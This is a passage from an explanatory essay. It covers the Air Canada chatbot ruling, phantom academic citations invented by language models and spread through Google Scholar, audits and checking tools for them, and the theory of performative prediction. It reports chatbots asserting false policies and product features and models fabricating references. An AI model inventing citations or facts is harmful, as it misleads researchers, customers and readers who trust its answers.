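Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He said the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

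Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 within 14 days, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages were meant to cover the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. The calculation contains two C$10 errors. By the tribunal's own figures for each fare, tax and charge, the difference was C$670.88, which is C$20 more than the damages awarded.

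Moffatt received roughly what the chatbot's false promise was worth, but Rivers did not order Air Canada to change its policy or offer late refunds to anyone else. The airline had already chosen to correct the chatbot rather than change its policy. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Many accounts of the case describe a different outcome. The full headline of Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*, for example, says that the airline "has to honor" the refund policy its chatbot made up.

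The award put the cost of the error on the company that ran the chatbot, whereas Soundslice had to pay for its importer itself.

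## Citations to papers that do not exist

A phantom reference is a citation to a work that nobody wrote. Like a fake precedent, it can spread from one document to the next, but no court rules on it, and readers learn that the work doesn't exist only if they look for it. Many will look on Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic writing, which may list the work anyway.

### How a model assembles a reference

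An academic reference has a fixed form: authors, year, title, journal, volume, pages and often a DOI (an identifier that leads to the work online). A language model can fill in every part with plausible details even when the paper does not exist.

In a Nature feature, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine a made-up citation that an AI model produced in a 2025 study. It attributes a paper on single-session interventions for mental health to Schleider, Abel and Weisz, in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* (2022). Schleider does study such interventions, Abel and Weisz have published with Schleider, and volume 18 is plausible for 2022. The DOI begins like the journal's other DOIs but doesn't link to anything.

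*GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on 40 research fields and found that they invented between 14% and 95% of their citations. These rates are for citations that no author has checked, so they are weak evidence of how many invented citations are published.

### How Google Scholar comes to list a missing paper

Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* explains, from a librarian's point of view, what happens next in Google Scholar. The software extracts the references from each paper it indexes and tries to match them to documents it already has. If it finds no match for a reference, it may create a record from the reference alone. The record is labeled "[CITATION]", usually has no link to a text, and shows how many papers cite the work.

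Google Scholar can create a record for a work it knows only from citations, which is useful when the work is real but not online, such as an old printed book. But a paper that does not exist can get the same kind of record. An author who finds the record sees a title, familiar names and a citation count, and may copy the reference without trying to open the paper. The new citation raises the count that the next author sees. Tay guesses that Google Scholar requires several citing papers before it creates a record.

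The phantom paper can then appear elsewhere. Some publishers' websites link each reference to the reader's own library, whose software may generate a normal-looking catalogue page for the paper and offer to request a copy. Chatbots that search the web can also mistake a phantom paper for a real one. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find one, it said the paper existed and pointed to the web page of another journal, which had only cited it.

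*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) gives an example from research on language models. Google Scholar listed "Distraction-based attack prompts" as a 2024 paper from the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The conference had published no such paper, but at least two later papers cited it. The researchers who cited it may have trusted the Google Scholar record, or a chatbot may have given each of them the reference.

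By contrast, the indexes OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to show only references that they can match to a work in their collections, according to Tay. This keeps phantom entries out, but if the matching is too loose, an index may count a phantom reference as a citation of a real paper with a similar title.

### The case of "Education governance and datafication"

Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, edits an academic journal. In December 2025 he received a manuscript that cited an article he had never written, as he explains in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026). The manuscript listed him as the author of "Education governance and datafication", published in the *European Educational Research Journal* in 2021. He had written for that journal, and he does study education, governance and datafication.

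He searched for the title on Google and found it listed with a different journal, the year 2022 and a second author, Nelli Piattoeva. The two had written together, but not for that journal or under that title. He then turned to Google Scholar, which had a [CITATION] record for the article. The record showed 43 citations when Tay looked into it.

Tay found papers citing the reference that were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so the obvious explanation, that a language model invented it, may be wrong. People could have created the reference by confusing two real works, since Williamson and Piattoeva published on related subjects in 2019 and 2020. But the citing papers came from very poor sources, so their dates may be inaccurate. The two versions of the reference that Williamson quotes give 2021 and 2022 as the publication year, so a paper dated 2019 could not have cited either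 version unless the paper was misdated.

Spennemann later studied 137 papers he found by tracing the phantom through Google and Google Scholar. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises his conclusion that such citations recombine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways. Nearly 30% of the cases were duplicates. Spennemann searched more widely than Tay, so his higher count does not show that citations to the phantom had tripled since Tay's.

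The duplicates could come from copying or from a model repeatedly inventing the same reference, as models do with package names. To test this, Spennemann examined ten AI-generated essays on datafication and school governance. Most of their references were genuine or partly accurate, but 9.2% were hallucinated, and one exactly matched the most common version of the Williamson phantom. This suggests that models may repeat the invention, but a model with web access might instead have found the reference online. By then the phantom was on so many web pages that it would be hard to tell whether a model had found it or invented it again.

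### An example that Elsevier made up

Phantom references circulated long before chatbots. The best-known one cites "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, which the publisher Elsevier made up to show authors how to format a reference. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired professor of statistics, tried to find the article and discovered that neither it nor its journal existed. Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017) reported that almost 400 papers in the Web of Science, a commercial citation index, cited it.

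Anne-Wil Harzing, a management professor, investigated and found that nearly 90% of the citations came from conference papers, nearly two-thirds of which were in Elsevier's Procedia series. She suspected that authors had written over Elsevier's template and forgotten to delete the example, or had not understood that they should. About 40 of the citing papers had appeared in established journals. The story reached newspapers in several countries, but two years later *The phantom reference strikes again* (Harzing, 2019) reported that the citation count had passed 500.

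This shows that editors and reviewers were letting citations to nonexistent works through well before 2022. It is weaker evidence that authors copy such citations from each other, because most of these authors probably took theirs straight from the template.

A reader's comment under the Retraction Watch article describes a clearer case of copying. In 1999 some researchers presented a poster but never published it. An influential PhD thesis on music and computing cited the poster as a paper, and hundreds of later authors repeated the citation. These later authors misspelled the researchers' names and gave one key duration as anything from 50 to 450 milliseconds. In 2008 the *Journal of New Music Research* invited the researchers to write a proper article. This gave later authors something to cite, which is about as close as a phantom reference can come to being made true, although the citations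 to a 1999 paper were still wrong.

### Two audits with very different counts

In May 2026, two research groups published audits of about 2.5 million papers each. Topaz and colleagues, in a letter to The Lancet, looked for individual fabricated references in biomedical papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered more fields and estimated how many references were fabricated, without determining which ones. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two designs.

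| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles | PubMed Central (a 10% sample) and three archives of preprints, papers that authors post before journal review: arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN |
| References | 125.6 million, of which they checked the 97.1 million with a DOI or PubMed number | 111 million |
| Sign of a phantom | The identifier leads to a different work, and no major database has the cited title | No major database has the cited title |
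| Handling of ordinary errors | Automatic filters, an AI model and manual checks remove them one by one | The rate of unmatched references from before ChatGPT is subtracted |
| Main result | 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | An estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 |

Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one of every 458 in 2025, and one of every 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), they used AI to separate fabrications from formatting differences such as shortened titles.

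Zhao and colleagues' software first looked up each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works, such as news articles, and cleaned up badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, the team searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

Some real references still had no match, because databases are incomplete and authors make mistakes. The unmatched rate had been fairly stable until late 2022, so the team took that rate as the normal level of error and counted only the excess. If N is the number of references, u the share that is unmatched and b the share that was unmatched before ChatGPT, then

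estimated hallucinated references = N × (u − b)

For example, if 1.0% of references normally go unmatched and 1.3% of a million references now do, the estimate would be 13,000 minus 10,000, or 3,000. Nobody could tell which of the 13,000 unmatched references those were. The team's calculation uses a regression, but it is based on the same subtraction.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science and law. Together, these came to about 12,700 references a month, nearly two-thirds of them in PubMed Central. The annual figure of 146,932 is a projection based on the trend continuing to the end of the year.

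These audits were similar in size, but their results differ widely. Topaz and colleagues' figures imply roughly one fabricated reference in 12,000 checked for 2025, if affected papers had as many fabrications that year as over the whole period. For the same archive in August 2025, Zhao and colleagues estimate one in 370, a rate more than 30 times as high.

Most of the gap probably comes from the references that Topaz and colleagues left out. An invented paper has no PubMed number, and it has a working DOI only if the model or the author attached another work's DOI, so many invented references would have been among the 28.5 million that the team never checked. The subtraction in the larger estimate counts every increase in unmatched references as hallucination, so that estimate would be too high if authors also began to cite more works that databases do not cover.

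It could also be too low. The method checks only titles, so it misses a reference that attributes a real title to the wrong authors. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, and "Education governance and datafication" would probably pass that test.

Smaller studies with manual checks help show which audit is closer to the truth. Naddaf and Quill report that Nature and the company Grounded AI screened just over 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. Nature's journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found 65 with at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 whose references were genuine, and 13 that they could not settle. Even if none of the other 3,900 had a reference of this kind, 1.6% of the publications screened did. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the year's 7 million publications would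 be affected.

Sakai and colleagues checked papers from three language technology conferences and found references to nonexistent papers in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). The two samples cover different fields, but in both, the share of affected papers in 2025 was many times higher than the one in 458 that Topaz and colleagues found. That figure is best read as a minimum. The tenfold rise they found between 2023 and early 2026 is more reliable, because they used the same method throughout.

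Neither audit proves that a language model wrote any particular reference. As Badalova and Mayr point out, the Lancet letter also mentions deliberate manipulation and paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fake papers. There is still good evidence that language models are the main cause. Zhao and colleagues found more hallucinated references in arXiv subfields where more of the abstracts showed signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern held for individual papers.

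### What gets past moderators and journals

ArXiv's moderators reject some submissions, but they do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that by August 2025 about 2.2% of their references were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. So the moderators were keeping out some of the worst manuscripts, probably because of their other faults. But far more manuscripts are accepted than rejected, and an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references still got through moderation.

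The team also took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and checked their published versions in PubMed Central. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the preprints' hallucinated references. This is a poor result for the journals' reviewers and copy editors, but the figure excludes any preprint that a journal rejected because of its references.

Rejections seem to remove many fake references. Joe Shockman, who runs Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that its software flags about ten times as many citations in submitted manuscripts as in published work. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of roughly 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. An editor who looks for fake references therefore has a fair chance of catching one, but once a journal has accepted the paper, the reference will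 probably stay.

Those that remain are hard to notice. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the growth came from papers with at most a tenth of their references unmatched. A reviewer who checks three of 40 references would usually miss a single fake one. Some editors miss them too. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* reports that at least nine of the 31 references in an editorial on academic freedom by the journal's own editors did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors.

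### Invented papers with real identifiers

A careful reader can expose a phantom reference by searching for the paper, but this becomes harder when somebody puts an invented paper online. 404 Media reported that researchers had found AI-generated papers on Zenodo under the names of scholars who do not exist. Zenodo is a public archive where anyone with a free account can upload a document and get a real DOI. Many of the papers had publication dates earlier than their upload dates. Some of the invented scholars also had profiles on ResearchGate, a social network for academics, that listed them as members of research groups. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar indexed the papers without checking them.

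Checking whether one of these cited papers exists won't reveal a problem, because the DOI works and the document opens, but the author and perhaps the research are made up. Someone could use the same method to upload a paper under the title of a well-known nonexistent one, much as an attacker can register a package name that models invent. The report contains no evidence that anyone has done this, and it is less obvious what they would gain than what the attacker would.

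Whole journals can be made up too. Dataconomy reports that a researcher named Heiss searched Google Scholar for bogus sources and found dozens of published articles that cited versions of non-existent studies and journals.

### How well automatic checkers work

Since 2025, programmers have released many tools that look up references in databases and flag those they cannot find. Badalova and Mayr tested five of these tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 had a serious problem, such as a wrong title, wrong authors or a DOI that did not work.

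| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

The false alarms matter most in practice because nearly all published references are real. Suppose 270 out of 100,000 references are phantoms, the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central. With the error rates in the table, RefChecker would flag about 262 of them and about 50,600 real references, so only about one flag in 200 would be right. Three documents are too few for reliable rates, and the tools may do much better on cleanly formatted text. Still, an editor could not reject a paper based on such a flag.

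*Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes another tool, which flagged 94 of 100 fake citations from papers accepted at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The test included no real citations, so it did not measure how often the tool flags those by mistake. The fakes were easier to recognize by their author lists than by their titles. On a scale from 0 to 100, the fake titles had an average similarity of 62.4 to the closest real title, and many were near 100. The average for the author lists was 8.0. A tool that compared only titles would therefore have approved many of the fakes.

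Better systems still leave a lot of work for people. Naddaf and Quill report that the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in manuscripts submitted to another AI conference, ICLR 2026, and flagged 9,000, or about 1.3%, for manual checks. For *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) searched research on computing education and narrowed 113,588 references down to 464 suspects, which they then had to check by hand. At one conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, they confirmed 3 hallucinated references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. Their standard was strict: they counted a reference only if it contained verifiably false information.

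The databases that such tools rely on also contain errors. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 of them, the reference in the published paper was correct and the publisher's data was garbled.

### Corrections and penalties

When someone finds a phantom reference in print, the journal can correct or retract the paper. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who specialises in detecting fabricated papers, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference listed *Nature* as the journal, and the DOI did not lead to his preprint. He reported it in January 2026, and in March the journal changed the reference to his real preprint. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the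 faulty citation came from a language model and slipped in during drafting.

That correction was easy because a real work could replace the non-existent one. Often no such work exists, and asking the author may not help. Retraction Watch describes an article in a Springer journal with a large number of non-existent references. The author supplied a new list, which contained more of them, and then a third list with real references.

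Correcting a single paper also does little to remove the phantom from Google Scholar, which builds its record from every paper that cites it. The record can survive as long as other papers still cite the phantom. To remove "Education governance and datafication", dozens of journals and book publishers would have to make corrections.

Some organisations are trying to deter researchers from submitting papers with hallucinated references. In 2026 arXiv began imposing one-year posting bans on researchers whose submissions contain them, according to a Nature report quoted in Mind Matters' *Bogus AI-gen citations are multiplying rapidly in research*. Springer Nature withdraws such submissions, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions. Johnston does not allow the authors to resubmit. The organisers of ACL's 2026 conference found citations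 to non-existent works in more than 100 papers they had already accepted and issued a statement on rejecting such papers.

Sakai and colleagues had argued against automatic penalties a few months earlier, because an author may have copied a phantom reference from Google Scholar or imported it through reference-management software without using AI. They would rather give authors a tool to check their references before submission and ask for corrections afterwards. They are right that a phantom reference does not prove AI use. But it does show that the author cited a work without reading it, and a penalty for that does not depend on where the reference came from. The stronger objection to a one-year ban is the checkers' error rate, so it is essential that a person confirms each case first.

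The burden would fall more heavily on researchers who have published less. Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors on arXiv papers with hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers. Such researchers may know the literature less well and have fewer colleagues to catch a mistake.

### Whether the conclusions change

Most phantom references probably don't change a paper's main result. A laboratory study gets its result from its own measurements, and many of its references only provide background, whereas a judge who cites *Twigg* is giving a reason for the decision. The dental researchers, whose paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate carbon emissions, said the faulty citation did not affect their conclusions. The Van der Geer reference supported no claim in papers whose authors had forgotten to delete it.

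This judgement rests on a few cases, because the large audits counted references without examining what authors had used them for. Chris Graf, who leads research integrity at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors can show that the rest of their paper is reliable, but that phantom references more often accompany wider problems in the content. An author who did not check whether a source exists may not have checked the analysis either. The conclusions of such a paper may well be wrong, and replacing the reference would not correct them.

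The references do matter directly when they are the evidence, as in a review of earlier studies. If three of the 20 trials a review cites never took place, the review includes results that nobody obtained. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who study research ethics, proposed in March 2026 that journals should treat this as fabricated data, and therefore as misconduct, if the nonexistent works directly support the findings. To correct such a paper, its authors have to remove the nonexistent studies and work out the result again, not just fix the reference list.

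## The theory of predictions that change what they predict

The sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his best-known example, a false rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make the bank fail. Merton added that believers then treat the failure as proof that the rumour was right from the start. People who make a model's false claim true go through similar steps, although some of them know that the claim was false.

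The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can take this reaction into account. Suppose some voters like to back a winner, so that a candidate will win 40% of the vote plus a quarter of whatever share is forecast. A forecast of 50% would lead to a result of 52.5%, but a forecast of 53.3% would come true.

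Their argument requires the result to change smoothly with the forecast. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the forecast and the result are equal. If people's reaction jumps suddenly, the line can cross the diagonal without touching it, and there may be no forecast that would come true once published.

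### A model and the data it brings about

Ordinary machine learning assumes that a model's predictions don't change the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where it describes statements such as "I apologize", which perform an act instead of describing one.

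Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D(θ) gives the data that arise once somebody deploys the model with those parameters. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a single data point z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

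The parameters appear twice in this formula because they determine both the predictions and the data used to test them. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data from its own deployment, so that retraining on those data gives the same model.

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new data, fit the next model to those data and repeat. Each new model θ′ minimises the average loss over D(θ), where θ is the previous model. If this process settles, it reaches a stable model, but a better one may exist.

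### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin. Each coin has a label X, which is either +1 or −1, and the label affects how the coin lands. So does the model's prediction:

chance of heads = 1/2 + μX + εθX

predicted chance of heads = 1/2 + θX

Here μ is the label's own effect, and ε is how strongly the coin responds to the prediction. Suppose μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, and the first model has θ = 0, so it predicts 50% for every coin. Coins labelled +1 then land heads 60% of the time, so retraining gives θ = 0.1. Once the model predicts 60% for these coins, they land heads 63% of the time, so the next retraining gives θ = 0.13, and the one after that gives 0.139. Repeated retraining approaches θ = μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143, while the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25.

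| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads, X = +1 | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 0.2500 |
| First retraining | 0.1 | 60.0% | 63.0% | 0.2340 |
| Second retraining | 0.13 | 63.0% | 63.9% | 0.2308 |
| Third retraining | 0.139 | 63.9% | 64.2% | 0.2299 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

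The optimal model exaggerates the odds but has a lower error than the stable model, which gives the right odds, because it makes the coins easier to predict. Even someone who knows a coin's exact odds can't be sure how it will land, so some error is unavoidable. If the chance of heads is p, the unavoidable squared error is p(1 − p), which is largest for a fair coin. Moving the chance from 64.3% to 67.5% cuts this error from 0.2296 to 0.2194, while the exaggeration of 7.5 percentage points adds back only 0.0056.

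A company that only studied its existing data would never choose the optimal model. When the coins behave as they do under the stable model, the more extreme optimal model has an error of 0.2411, compared with the stable model's 0.2296. The optimal model's error falls to 0.2250 only after it is deployed and the coins respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use *learning* for the ordinary way of reducing error, which is to fit the current data. They use *steering* for reducing error by moving the data towards something easier to predict.

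### When retraining settles down

The coin settles quickly because it responds weakly and smoothly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity of the data to the model is ε. If the model's parameters move by a certain distance, the data move by at most ε times that distance. The earth mover's distance measures how far the data have moved. It is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, counting both how much probability has to move and how far.

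The other two symbols describe the loss. γ is its minimum curvature. When γ is high, a graph of the loss against the parameters looks like a steep-sided bowl, so a small change in the data can't move the lowest point, which is the best model, very far. β is the fastest rate at which the slope of that graph can change as the data or the parameters change. When β is high, a slight change in the data can move the best model a long way.

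Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.3, and the distance shrinks from 0.143 to 0.043, then 0.013, then 0.004.

Retraining may never settle if the loss function isn't curved or smooth enough, or if the data change too much in response to the model's predictions. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 1/2 and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

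A newer result, from Hardt (2026) in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, covers some cases in which people respond strongly. It assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video whose watch time a platform wants to predict. Suppose people would watch a video for one minute unprompted, and each predicted minute adds two more because the platform promotes the video. Starting from a prediction of zero, plain retraining gives predictions of 1, 3, 7 and then 15 minutes, which keep growing without limit.

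Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions. With a penalty of strength 4, successive predictions are 0.2, 0.28 and 0.312 minutes, approaching one third of a minute. People would then watch for about 1.67 minutes, so the prediction is far too low. But a video that people would watch for twice as long unprompted gets twice the prediction, so the platform still ranks the videos correctly.

Hardt also shows how a developer can stop retraining early when the response is linear, as it is for the coin. The first two retrainings changed θ by 0.1 and then by 0.03. The ratio of those changes, 0.3, is the strength of the response, and the developer can use it to calculate the stable value directly.

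This theory is better established as mathematics than as a description of real people. Observing a distribution map would require deploying many different models and recording how each one changed the data, which is expensive and sometimes unethical. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has collected such a dataset. Researchers typically invent people's response to a model, and sometimes apply it to real data. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, took real credit histories and simulated how applicants would change their finances to get a better score from the bank's model.

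### Stable models that perform badly

If people respond only slightly to a model's predictions, a stable model is usually close to optimal. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. However, L can be so large that this bound is useless.

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case in which the only stable model is the worst one possible. Deploying a model with parameter θ produces the single data value z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². If β and γ are 1, ε is 0.75, and θ ranges from −4 to 4, the performative risk is −0.25θ². This is lowest at the two ends of the range and highest at zero, which is the stable model. Lower loss is better, even when it is negative.

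A company that starts at the best value, θ = 4, observes z = 3 and has a loss of −4. On those data, θ = 3 would give a loss of −4.5, so the company switches to it. But the switch changes the data, and the actual loss is −2.25. The next retraining lowers θ to 2.25 and raises the loss to −1.27. Each update reduces the loss on the data the company already has, but raises it after deployment and moves θ closer to zero. The convergence condition still holds, since 0.75 is less than γ/β.

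This example proves that retraining can go badly wrong, but it doesn't show how often. Under an extra condition on how the data respond, Miller and colleagues found that the performative risk is bowl-shaped when ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for convergence. The coin example is within this bound, with ε = 0.3 and γ/(2β) = 0.5. Even then, a company that wants the optimal model needs to estimate how people will respond, because retraining alone leads only to the stable one.

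Some researchers compare a stable model to an echo chamber. The model's predictions influence the data it later receives, and those data contain no evidence against it.

### Passing the tests and failing anyway

Such a model may pass even thorough tests of its predictions. A tester could collect many predictions with their outcomes and look for patterns in the errors, such as outcomes that are consistently higher than predicted for one group of people. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a developer can always find a predictor that passes a chosen set of such tests, even if the predictions influence the outcomes abruptly. Finding it takes little more data or computing than it would if the predictions had no influence.

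The same paper gives an example of how little this can be worth. The probability of an event is always one percentage point higher than the model predicts if the prediction is 50% or lower, and one point lower if the prediction is above 50%, so no single prediction is exactly right. But suppose the model predicts either 50% or 50.1%, choosing at random with equal chance. The event then happens 51% of the time after the first prediction and 49.1% after the second, so the predictions and the outcomes both average 50.05%.

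A test could detect the problem only by distinguishing 50% from 50.1%, and the model can make that gap arbitrarily small. The error on any fixed test that changes smoothly with the prediction therefore shrinks towards zero. Yet the model is useless, because its squared error is about 0.25, as bad as any prediction can do here. A model that always predicted 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time and have a squared error of just 0.01.

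A model that always predicted 100% would get exactly the same score, since the event would then happen 99% of the time. If the event is a student leaving school, the two models produce opposite results for the students, but the developer can't use accuracy to choose between them. Perdomo argues that forecasters therefore have to consider what their predictions cause, as well as whether they come true.

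If a model wrongly attributes a feature to a product and people then add that feature, the model's claim will pass any later test of accuracy. Passing does not show that the model had any information about the product when it first produced the claim, or that the feature improved the product.

### How far one provider can move people

Whether steering is worth a company's while depends on how much its decisions change people's behaviour. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure this. For each person u, let z(u) be that person's current behaviour and z_f(u) what it would be if the company made some change f. Then

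P = the largest value, over all changes f the company could make, of the average over people of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

An investigator can estimate a lower limit for P from the effect of any one change, without knowing the company's prices, profits or aims. In a published study of search advertising, for example, moving an advertisement from the second position to the first raised its clicks per display by 0.0048, from about 0.0233, an increase of 21%.

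A company with little performative power, P, gains little by steering. Hardt and colleagues proved that a model fitted to existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum, where L is again the rate at which the loss changes with the data. In their model of a market, a monopoly has the most power if it can tailor its decisions to each person. If two companies compete with services that are perfect substitutes, neither has any power, because customers leave whichever demands more of them. Real customers switch less readily, so the result is best read as a tendency for competition to reduce performative power.

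A measurement of a chatbot maker's power depends heavily on which people it averages over. ChatGPT's false claim about importing guitar tablature had almost no effect on average across all ChatGPT users, but it changed the year's plan of work at the small company that received the misdirected users. An investigator who took only the average across all users would conclude that the chatbot's maker had almost no power.

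Competition may also protect people less from things that chatbots make up than from deliberate steering by companies. In Hardt and colleagues' theory, companies that act separately each have limited power, but if they collude, their power adds up to that of a monopoly. Chatbot makers' power can add up without collusion. When all five models that Churilov tested made up the same package name, they pushed programmers the same way.

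### How well the theory fits invented features and citations

A chatbot that claims a product has a certain feature is describing the present, not making a forecast. If the maker adds the feature three months later, the chatbot's earlier answers were still false. By contrast, a forecaster who expects voters to react to a forecast can allow for that reaction, publish 53.3%, and be right on election day. Nor is the chatbot's claim performative in the philosophers' sense, since mentioning a feature doesn't add it to the product in the way that issuing a judge's order puts it into effect.

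The response also comes in jumps, because a feature either exists or doesn't, and a maker adds it when enough people have asked. Suppose that a share q of a model's answers say the feature exists, that the maker builds it if q is above 0.3, and that the next model learns whether it now exists. If q starts at 0.5, the maker builds the feature and q rises to 1. If q starts at 0.2, the maker doesn't build it and q falls to 0. Both end points are stable, and at each one the model's answers about the feature are correct.

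The theorem about a single stable model therefore does not apply here, because it requires the data to respond gradually. The point about echo chambers still applies. Someone looking only at the final data could not tell that the feature exists because an early model happened to claim it in half its answers rather than a fifth.

A distribution map also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever was deployed before. But if OpenAI brought back the version of ChatGPT that sent people to Soundslice in early 2025, its claim about tablature would now be correct, because Soundslice still has the importer. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a "stateful" version of the theory, in which the next data depend on the current data as well as on the model. The stateful version suits buildings, laws and software better, because people seldom remove them as soon as the reason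 for them has gone.

It also allows for delayed responses. Drivers react to a navigation system within hours, while borrowers may take years to learn what a bank's model rewards. A software maker also takes time to respond, and a new model without the error may be released before it does. This can't happen in the standard theory, which assumes that everyone finishes responding before the next retraining.

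The number of people who respond also matters. The theory measures change as an average over a population, such as all of a bank's applicants. When one programmer builds a feature that a chatbot invented, this changes only one of the many millions of facts the chatbot might state. ε is then tiny, and the best model that takes adoption into account is almost the same as the best model that ignores it. This conclusion holds for chatbots, so a developer trying to raise a model's overall accuracy can safely ignore adopted errors. It doesn't help the maker of the product, who bears the whole effect.

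Phantom references fit the idea of a population better, because many authors copy them, with no single builder and no obvious threshold. But the theory also leaves out whether the data are true, since D(θ) describes only the data that people collect. If enough papers cite a work that nobody wrote, a model that cites it too will fit the published record well and could even be stable.

In the theory, each version of a model learns from the effects of the previous one. This is only partly true of chatbots, because their training text comes from the whole web, including pages written by rival models and by people who never used the chatbot. A new feature's help page is a tiny part of that text. The convergence theorem also requires a smooth, bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have. Formulas such as μ/(1 − ε) therefore can't predict where a chatbot's false claims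 will settle.

Some newer language-model systems help to produce their own training data. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) study such systems in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*. In their test, a router determined which responses the system sampled, and those responses trained the router's next version, so an error in one round affected the data for the next. The researchers found that ordinary confidence intervals, which account only for uncertainty within the current round, can miss the stable value much more often than they should. The theory describes such a router far better than it describes a chatbot whose false claim leads a stranger to write code.

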